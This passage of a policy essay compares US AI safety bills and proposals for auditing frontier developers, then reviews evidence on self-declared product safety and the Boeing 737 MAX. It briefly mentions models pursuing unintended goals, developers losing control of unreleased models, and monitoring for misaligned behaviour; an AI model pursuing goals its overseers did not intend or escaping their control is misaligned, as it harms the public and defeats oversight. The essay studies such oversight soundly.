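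The bill doesn't explicitly require a developer's documents to be accurate for the shield to apply. The transparency report must summarise the results of Larch's assessments, so the families could argue that a false summary doesn't count. Larch would reply that it had accurately summarised the results of a bad test. The bill doesn't require any agency to read the protocol or the report, so the families' lawyer might be the first person to examine them closely.

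Larch might not even need to publish them. The publication conditions would apply only if Larch reasonably foresaw a material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This is similar to the first version of SB 1047, because Larch's own prediction would replace the filing.

The bill would also deem developers compliant in several other ways. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could agree to be bound by the EU requirements for general-purpose models, or make an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Read literally, the bill would count either agreement as compliance even if the developer had not followed its protocol. A developer that used the federal option would have to certify the agreement to the Illinois attorney general. A materially false certificate would violate the act, but the bill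 sets no penalty for it. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also count, so Larch might qualify in Illinois through what it had already done for California.

OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444 in April 2026, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Legal experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and OpenAI later changed its position on it. METR's July comparison lists SB 315, not SB 3444, as the Illinois law on frontier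 models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

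Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also publish a framework, file a disclosure statement and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, much as in Illinois. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Larch could not make the audit easy by promising almost nothing.

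The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report and every summary of internal-use risk that a developer sends in. This duty is stronger than California's, but it doesn't cover the transparency reports on developers' websites. A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. The draft is inconsistent about audit reports, because another provision would give the Under Secretary only a redacted copy.

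The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Under the bill, measures are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would check whether Larch ran the biology test it promised, while a verifier could find that the test was too weak to support the company's safety decisions.

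The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to Larch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larch could not hold back a bad one. Larch would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have seven more to judge whether they were enough. If the university's trial came out later and the verifier concluded from it that its own earlier finding no longer held, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

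A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had not fixed it. The verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill does not give developers this immunity, so Larch's victims could still sue Larch under ordinary state law, but they would have great difficulty suing the verifier that had approved its safeguards.

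The federal rule on false statements is narrower than California's in one respect, because it only prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in its transparency report. If Larch's staff honestly but unreasonably relied on multiple-choice questions, California could fine the company, but the federal rule would not apply. The federal rule is broader in the subjects it covers, which are all those the report must address, including intended uses and the involvement of outside evaluators, as well as catastrophic risk.

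The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, Larch could be fined up to $100 million for 100 days. False information in a disclosure statement would cost $10,000 a day. The largest developers must also report to the Under Secretary on how they responded to the verifier's findings. A material misrepresentation in that report carries the $1 million daily fine even without proof that the company knew it was false.

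The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. If Larch asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding that stated its factual basis, and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

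The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, as the agency did when it sought an order against Larch under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the Secretary would have better evidence than that agency, because a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", so it is unclear who would win if the evidence were evenly balanced. The standard for later review favours the Secretary, because a court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

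The bill would also displace much of the state law on these filings by barring states from imposing their own duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this provision targets. California would probably lose its power to fine Larch for an honest but unreasonable claim, and no federal rule on transparency reports would replace it.

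### The measures compared

| Measure and status | What the developer files | Who reads it | Legal effect | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework, transparency reports, confidential internal-use summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services, with a duty to review incident reports only | Framework binds the developer; no presumption of truth | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers; excuse for reasonable good faith |
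| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services, with a duty to review incident reports only | Framework binds the developer; no protection from other laws | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers; same excuse |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly procedural audit | Public; auditor with access to internal records; state agencies | Framework binds the developer; auditor checks process | $1,000 a day for false disclosure statements; other fines similar to California's |
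| California SB 1047, first version; vetoed in 2024 after amendment | Certificate that the model lacks hazardous capability | New state office | Exemption from the main safety duties | Perjury if knowing; none for an honest error reported and corrected in time |
| Colorado SB 24-205, repealed in May 2026 before taking effect | Documents for customers, public statement | Customers; attorney general on demand | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Up to $20,000 per violation, and probable loss of the presumption |
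| Colorado SB 26-189, due in January 2027 | Technical documents for customers | Customers | Helps to divide liability between developer and customer | Deceptive trade practice, usually after 60 days to correct it |
| California SB 813, early versions; not law in July 2026 | Evidence for certification | Private certifier | Protection in injury and property lawsuits | Risk of losing the certificate |
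| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced; not law in July 2026 | Safety protocol and transparency report, or a substitute | Public; no agency has a duty to read them | Shield from liability for critical harms | No stated penalty, though a false report might forfeit the shield |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Transparency reports; for larger developers also a framework, audits, internal-use summaries and verifier's assessments | Public; auditor; licensed verifier; Under Secretary | No presumption or shield for developers; government must justify emergency orders | Up to $1 million a day for knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |

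## Three views on how much weight a developer's filing deserves

These measures differ so much partly because their supporters disagree about how far to trust a developer. Suppose Larch plans to release its model tomorrow and nobody outside the company has checked the biology claim. Some people would allow the release, accept the claim for now and punish Larch if it turned out to be false. Others would give the claim about as much weight as an advertisement until an independent body verified it. The strictest would keep the model off the market until Larch showed that it met a government safety standard.

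Many of the people involved hold more than one of these views. Dean Ball, a policy writer who defends California's light approach, helped Brundage and colleagues write their proposal for outside audits. Girish Sastry also helped write it and later signed a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards. Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law in 2025, and by November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the power to block releases.

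### Accept filings and punish false ones

Larch's engineers know more about its model than any official does, because they chose the training data, ran the tests and saw which results looked odd. An official would have to learn all this from the file. Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that new models had been arriving every three to four months. If an agency spent six months checking Larch's report, Larch might already have replaced the model by the time the agency finished.

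Ball admits that the public relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs". He still calls this "the best option on the table", because he doubts that officials could write good safety standards for a technology that changes so fast, and he thinks bad ones would probably make matters worse. For example, if a 2023 statute had required a multiple-choice biology exam, Larch might still be running it and reporting the score long after its own testers had decided that the exam measured very little. On this reasoning, the California Legislature was right to let developers decide what their frameworks contain.

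Several leading labs already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but Anthropic (2025) warned that competition could tempt them to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and gave this as a reason for endorsing SB 53. The law turned a patchwork of self-regulation into concrete duties with penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Anthropic also welcomed the law's protection for whistleblowers, which matters because the people most likely to know that a biology test was poor are the ones who ran it.

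Anthropic had something to gain from the law. By its own account, it already did what the bill would require, so complying would take little extra work, and the law would also bind its rivals. But it asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also supports the law, but says its value will depend on how well California carries it out and whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

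European manufacturers defend self-assessment for ordinary products on similar grounds. Orgalim, a trade association, argues in *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026) that Module A, the general EU version of the procedure Alder uses for its job screener, should remain the default. It "strongly objects" to the idea that Module A is an opt-out from outside assessment. Orgalim bases its case on responsibility, because the manufacturer writes the file, carries out the assessment and answers for the product if it doesn't comply.

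Orgalim accepts that the right procedure depends on the type and degree of risk. It also wants an EU market surveillance authority to check goods after sale. But it would keep technical documentation and test results out of the planned digital product record. Authorities could obtain them only by making a reasoned request, much as the AI Act already requires for Alder's file.

All of this depends on someone finding the false filings and on penalties large enough to matter. If Larch thought the attorney general had a one-in-ten chance of catching a single false statement, SB 53's $1 million maximum would make the expected fine at most $100,000, less than 0.02% of the revenue of any developer large enough to face it. Larch might worry much more about its reputation or lawsuits, but those risks also arise only if somebody finds out.

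Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even a substantial one that the company itself has found in a model already in use. So Larch could report the danger accurately, avoiding any fine for false statements, and keep selling the model if its own framework allowed that.

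ARI's other main complaint is that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments, and here Ball agrees. He asks readers to imagine that Walmart had to publish its accounts but auditing didn't exist. Soon after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and within 24 hours the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the law and could owe millions in fines. Ball took no position on the allegation, because he was advising an organisation drafting a report on how the law was working. But he objected that no trusted institution could settle the dispute, which left people arguing about it on the internet.

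Ball would therefore let developers choose their own safety rules for now, but wants outsiders to verify that developers follow them. He expected the time to be right for such checks within a year or two. He thought lawmakers in California and New York were probably right to drop the audit clauses from their early drafts, which hadn't settled who would do the audits, what qualifications auditors would need or who would oversee them.

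### Credit only what an outsider has verified

Brundage and colleagues think Larch could not settle the matter by publishing everything. They point to the mixed record of companies in other industries at "checking their own homework", and argue that many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. Larch's full biology test, for instance, might help someone build a weapon.

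They propose that independent auditors get secure access to what the public can't see, such as the inside of the model, records of its training and of the company's decisions, and interviews with staff. The auditors would check whether the company's claims are true. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

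- people misusing a model on purpose, for example in cyberattacks;
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended, such as pursuing the wrong goal;
- theft of the model or of users' data;
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside it before anyone sells it.

An audit proves less when the auditor has to take more on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, examine the company more broadly, and depend less on its statements. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule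 out significant deception by the company. The proposal describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

A level 1 auditor of Larch might rerun the biology tests on a copy of the model that Larch supplied. A level 2 auditor might also interview the testers and read the results Larch left out of its report. Neither could be sure that Larch hadn't supplied a weaker copy. So anyone who insisted on ruling out deception before crediting a filing would, for now, have to ignore almost everything developers file. The view is more workable if a filing gets more weight the deeper the audit behind it.

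That weight should also expire. A change to the model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so the paper recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when an important one fails. Under that rule, the hospital's lawyers and the insurer who kept citing Larch's claim for two years would have had to check whether it was still current.

Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from the proposal. Not all the authors endorse every part of it.

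Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no money from AI companies, wants government to license competing private verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so trying to write perfect, permanent rules won't work. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, which would set the goal in law but let verifiers develop their own methods for judging whether a company had met it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea back to at least April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI.

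Ball used OpenAI's Codex to estimate that public companies in the United States pay their financial auditors less than 0.1% of revenue on average. As a rough guide, an AI developer with $500 million in revenue would pay less than $500,000 a year for verification at that rate. The first assessments could cost a good deal more, because AI verifiers would still be working out their methods, whereas accountants have had centuries to agree on what to check.

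If Larch passes a procedural audit like Illinois's, it may have proved only that it kept a weak promise. King compares this kind of audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that the student has answered the question, which is much quicker than judging whether the argument is good.

Brundage and his co-authors reply that auditors should choose their own measures instead of validating the ones the company picked. Fathom and King would have a licensed verifier judge whether the safeguards are adequate. That answers the objection about weak promises, but it means a private firm has to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and two competent firms could reach opposite conclusions about Larch. Some companies would also escape this judgement, because the FRONTIER Act requires it only of developers that pass both a revenue and a spending threshold. King points out that a research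 company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything.

Auditors may also come to serve the companies they check. Ball, who favours verification, says it could fail this way if verifiers become too lenient or join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep new companies out. He also says it could turn into box-ticking. King expects competition to help, because no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That may be true, but a developer might also prefer a verifier that rarely finds anything wrong, and under the FRONTIER Act it could choose which licensed verifier to hire.

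Supporters have several answers to this. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. They propose standard contracts to make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Fathom relies on the threat that a verifier will lose its licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

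That threat would work best where failures are frequent. If a verifier wrongly approved a hundred models and none of them caused a catastrophe for ten years, its work would look sound. Somebody would have to repeat its assessments to catch the errors sooner. Other industries have better evidence on how auditors behave when their clients pay them.

### Make the developer prove its case before release

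On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asks Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The organisations include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as individuals.

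The signatories argue that outsiders can't tell what the most advanced models can do, or whether companies keep their safety commitments. They say AI companies haven't been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They therefore want mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including internally. They also ask Congress to let states pass stricter laws. About two weeks later, the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, though the letter had warned that roughly this approach would not be enough.

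The letter doesn't specify who would have to prove what. But if Larch needed a licence to release its model, Larch would be seeking the order, so it would bear the burden of persuasion. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Larch would then lose and couldn't release the model, whereas it won on such evidence when the agency sought the order. Congress could get this result by requiring a licence, without writing a new presumption.

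A week before the letter, OpenAI had made its own appeal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common tests and independent assessment. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He wrote that developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues its task in ways that violate what people intended. He also endorsed SB 813, the California certification bill, which had already passed the legislature.

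On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment. Five months earlier, the company had supported the liability shield in Illinois. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, cautioned that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

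Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Three of them bear directly on filings, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or began to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
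- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test each frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, or training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

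The other two would slow AI development, for instance by making companies wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

An evaluator inside Larch could see the biology questions and ask about the results missing from the report. But Amodei's argument for compulsion applies even if Larch is honest. He wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are. He also wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The coalition had asked for the same thing, but the FRONTIER Act would displace much of the state law on these subjects.

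Amodei's plan seems weaker on the burden of proof than it first looks. He would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, through "a well-defined administrative process". Unless Congress provided otherwise, officials who wanted to block Larch's model would probably have to show that the risk was unacceptable, and Larch would prevail if the evidence were evenly balanced.

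OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to putting the burden on developers in a memo published the same day. They proposed requiring labs to prove their safeguards before their models crossed each new capability threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company uses regulation to shut out its rivals. He had been making the charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported on an earlier round of the dispute in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He argues that testing and paperwork are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small companies that build custom models can't. A fixed cost does take a larger share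 of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million assessment, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion and half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

Amodei had already answered this in August, when he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, as Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most capable models. Lehane, too, would regulate only a handful of well-resourced labs. These exemptions would deal with most of Sacks's point about cost, but they leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

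Sacks also objects to delay. He thinks a "DMV for AI", named after the US state offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting in long queues for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair answer about competition, but it doesn't address delay, because restaurants don't need an inspector to approve each new dish. Exempting small companies wouldn't shorten Larch's wait either. The length of the queue would depend on how many skilled testers the government had and whether the law gave them a deadline.

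Ball's doubts about officials' competence apply most strongly to this view, since officials would have to write the standard as well as judge whether Larch had met it. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already develops ways of testing advanced models, though it has no power to regulate. King wants Congress to invest heavily in it, and notes that the draft bill that the FRONTIER Act came from would have authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029. King would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials, but the Center's expertise could help an agency set a standard and judge the evidence Larch submitted.

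Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks fears that Anthropic will get rules too heavy for its competitors, while Karpf doesn't want Amodei, its chief executive, to have so much say over the rules. A standard that officials wrote with their own experts would partly address both complaints, provided those experts weren't all on loan from the labs.

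Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

### Five questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. But much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

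1. **Are self-declarations accurate?** Orgalim's case is strongest if manufacturers who assess their own products are nearly always right, because outside review would then add cost and find little. If many of them are wrong, their legal responsibility isn't making them careful enough.

2. **Does filing lead to review?** Anyone who would accept filings first and punish false ones later needs somebody to read them eventually. If nobody does, the policy amounts to default acceptance, whatever fines the statute contains.

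3. **How reliable are frontier developers' reports?** Ball is willing to trust the labs for now, while the coalition says they have already hidden too much. Their record of omissions, corrections and broken commitments should show which is closer to the truth. A good record in toys or machinery wouldn't settle this, because a frontier model is much harder to test.

4. **What does acceptance do to incentives?** A developer that expects people to believe its report may test less thoroughly, or choose tests that its model will pass. One that fears a large fine may test more, or it may simply claim less. Auditors respond to incentives too, so the same question applies to whoever verifies the report.

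5. **Who can disprove a filing?** Larch has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. If outsiders with enough money and access can still show that a claim is false, punishment after the fact may be enough. If they usually can't, most disputes will go to whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof, and there is a much stronger case for making Larch bear it.

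## Are self-declarations accurate? Products, aircraft and safety cases

Makers' claims about their own products are easiest to check for ordinary goods. The maker of a kettle usually assesses it and signs a declaration for it, much as Alder does for its job screener, but an inspector can also buy the kettle and test it in a laboratory against a published standard. Several organisations have done this with hundreds of products at a time, and in each of the tests below, about half or more of the products failed.

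### Kettles, chargers and cheap gadgets

Between October 2021 and March 2022 the Office for Product Safety and Standards (2023), the UK's product regulator, bought 50 models in each of 15 categories, including kettles, dolls, phone chargers and scented candles. Half came from shops and half from online sellers. The regulator received results for only 34 of the 50 smart speakers, so it left that category out of its totals, which cover 700 models in 14 categories. Of these, 360 met every requirement tested, and 81 had faults that could cause harm.

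The other 259 had labelling or marking faults that would probably not affect safety. Eight sets of children's nightwear, for example, lacked a required label or fire warning, but the fabric passed the flammability test. By contrast, 18 of the 50 phone chargers broke open when the laboratory dropped them, exposing live parts at 230 volts. A missing label makes a maker's signed declaration of conformity false just as an exposed live part does, so a count of false declarations overstates the danger.

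All 50 button batteries failed. The packaging of 43 gave way too easily in tests of whether a child could get the battery out, and a child who swallows one can die. The batteries were the only products that the laboratory judged against a voluntary 2021 specification instead of a regulation or an official standard. Excluding them raises the share of products that fully complied from 51% to 55%.

The regulator warns against using these figures to estimate nationwide compliance, because its buyers didn't choose products at random. In shops, they looked for the products with the most shelf space and asked staff what sold best. Online, they searched Google and then sorted each retailer's range by popularity or number of reviews. The regulator calculated no margins of error, because doing so requires knowing each product's chance of selection.

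The bias could be in either direction. Popular products probably come from companies with more to lose, but the buyers usually bought no more than three products from any brand, which gave small brands more weight than their share of sales. The regulator broke down its results by category and place of purchase, not by who had assessed the product, so the study can't isolate the effect of self-declaration.

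A 2022 study by the TIC Council, which represents companies that sell testing, inspection and certification, covered only self-declared goods. Its members bought 120 electrical products, including hair dryers, toasters and space heaters, in seven EU countries. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), they picked well-known and unknown brands at random from shop shelves, and took only products with a CE marking and no sign of outside assessment. In laboratory tests, 85 products failed, and 28 of those were dangerous, for instance because they could start a fire.

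These companies would sell more tests and certificates if governments lost faith in self-declaration. They also designed the study and bought the products. Fredrik Wennersten, chief certification officer of a certification business at the testing company Intertek, bought 20 of them in four shops in northern Stockholm. The result is more credible because the laboratory had no ties to the council and applied only the safety clauses of the official standards, although those clauses did include warnings.

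The industry has weaker evidence for its claim that dangerous products are becoming more common. In Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), Wennersten writes that the share of dangerous products rose from 17% to 23%. The title dates the earlier survey to 2017, but BMTA, another industry body, dates it to 2012. With 120 products, chance alone could easily move the dangerous share by seven percentage points in either direction, more than the six-point increase.

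Public authorities test products without selling certificates. In 2025, 19 of them from 13 European countries tested 173 cheap electronic products, such as USB fans and shavers, for lead, cadmium and other restricted substances. In the laboratory, 86 products failed, according to the EU-funded programme's final report, published in Slovenian as JACOP's *Nevarne snovi v pripomočkih*. A separate check of each product's CE marking and contact details found faults in 41. Altogether, 91 products failed one check or both.

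So 36 products failed both checks and 50 failed only in the laboratory. An official who looked only at markings would have passed 132 products, 50 of which contained illegal amounts of a restricted substance. The markings were still informative, since 36 of the 41 products with faulty markings also failed in the laboratory. Similarly, a clerk who checks that Larch's report is complete has good reason to look further if the filing is sloppy, but a tidy filing is weak grounds for skipping further checks.

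Once the laboratory has found too much lead, EU rules presume that the product poses a serious risk, so the authority doesn't have to show that the lead would hurt anyone. This presumption works against the maker and is based on a measurement that someone else took.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

Authorities mostly test products they already suspect. British local authorities choose many of theirs by risk, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* shows that 457 of the 598 products in that programme (76%) failed in 2021–22. In the same year, 49% of the products in the regulator's own basket of popular goods failed. The types of product also differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the higher figure would think that products in British shops fail much more often.

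The Swedish Chemicals Agency says in *Inspection of Home Electronics 2025* that it will keep checking low-cost electronics because it knows it finds many faults there. This makes sense on a small budget, since each test costs money and the aim is to get bad products off the shelves, but it is a poor way to estimate how often makers' declarations are true.

| Test | What the buyers chose | Products that failed |
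|---|---|---|
| Office for Product Safety and Standards, 2021–22 | Popular goods, in shops and online | 340 of 700 (49%) |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards programme, 2021–22 | Goods that local authorities mostly picked by risk | 457 of 598 (76%) |
| TIC Council study, 2022, as described by Nemko | Self-declared electrical goods from shops | 85 of 120 (71%) |
| JACOP, 2025 | Electronic goods costing about €10 on average | 91 of 173 (53%) |

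Where the seller operates also seems to matter. In the sweep of cheap electronics, 49 of the 69 products bought online failed the laboratory test, compared with 37 of the 104 from shops, according to the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*. An online seller may be able to close its website and disappear more easily than a shop with a fixed address and a local reputation. But low prices don't fully explain the failures. The European Commission (2026) reported that 71 radio-controlled toys, 81% of those tested in another part of the programme, failed at least one check, although their average price was €40.

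These numbers can't be used to estimate a general rate of false declarations. But about one in nine of the popular goods in the British basket had a fault that could cause harm, which makes it hard to believe that makers are nearly always right about their own products. Orgalim could fairly answer that many of its members make industrial machinery, which none of these tests covered.

### Does outside certification do better?

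A self-declared charger that breaks open is evidence against self-declaration, but it doesn't prove that a certifier would have caught the fault. To show that, someone would have to buy certified and self-declared products of the same kind, in the same way, and compare them.

The testing industry ran several studies between 2012 and 2017. Nemko mentions that they included goods with no certification mark, but neither Nemko nor Intertek gives a failure rate for goods that had one, so their accounts don't allow a comparison between the two groups. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because a company that pays for a certificate it doesn't legally need may already be more careful than its rivals. Its products might pass more often even if the certifier did nothing useful.

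Compulsory certification can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because governments tend to require it for the most dangerous products. The Australian and New Zealand scheme for electrical equipment (EESS) requires a certificate for its riskiest class, Level 3, but not for Level 1. Laboratories tested equipment from both levels for EESS's *2018 2019 Check Testing Report* (2023). But officials chose the equipment partly because of past incidents, recalls and failed tests, so any difference between the two levels would partly reflect how they chose it.

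Toys look more promising, because Europe and the United States regulate the same product differently. In the EU, a toy maker can verify its own toy against harmonised standards or go to a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Toy safety*. In the US, a laboratory that the regulator accepts must test every toy meant for children aged 12 and under.

For its *TIE Shopping Exercise 2025 report* (2025), the toy makers' association Toy Industries of Europe bought 70 toys from online platforms that deliver to Belgium and France. An outside laboratory found that 96% broke EU rules and 86% had serious safety problems. But the association, whose members compete with the third-party sellers it bought from, chose only unbranded toys and unknown brands, and deliberately included toys that looked identical to ones with known safety problems. In the British sample, under toy rules that came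 from the EU, 11 of 50 popular dolls (22%) and 32 of 50 children's scooters (64%) failed to comply. The failure rate for toys under this kind of system therefore depends on which toys the testers choose.

Compulsory testing hasn't cleared unsafe toys from American shops either. Murray (2024), in *Teresa Murray Testimony*, told a US government commission about companies that "either don't know or don't care about safety standards". The worst problems she described were imported toys, counterfeits, and recalled toys still on sale. A list of problems doesn't show how often toys fail, so it can't show which system works better. But it suggests why the difference might be smaller than expected, since a seller who ignores the law can skip the American test as easily as sign a false European declaration.

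Some sellers forge the certificate instead. Savov (2022), in *Counterfeit Certificates in the TIC industry*, calls fake certificates a major means of trading in counterfeit goods. He helps lead an international task force on the problem. A certificate is weak evidence until somebody confirms it with the body that supposedly issued it.

Three well-documented disasters show which check was missing between the person who wrote the safety document and the people who relied on it. They can't show how often such documents are wrong, because investigators study disasters and not the thousands of approvals that turn out fine.

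### Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators scrutinize aircraft far more than toys. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new model before airlines can fly it, but US law lets the agency delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees could approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS acted on the reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

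Boeing wrote the assessment of how dangerous such a failure would be, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor itself, which would also have set off several other alarms in the cockpit. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about that result but did not report it to the agency.

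In 2016 Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing it.

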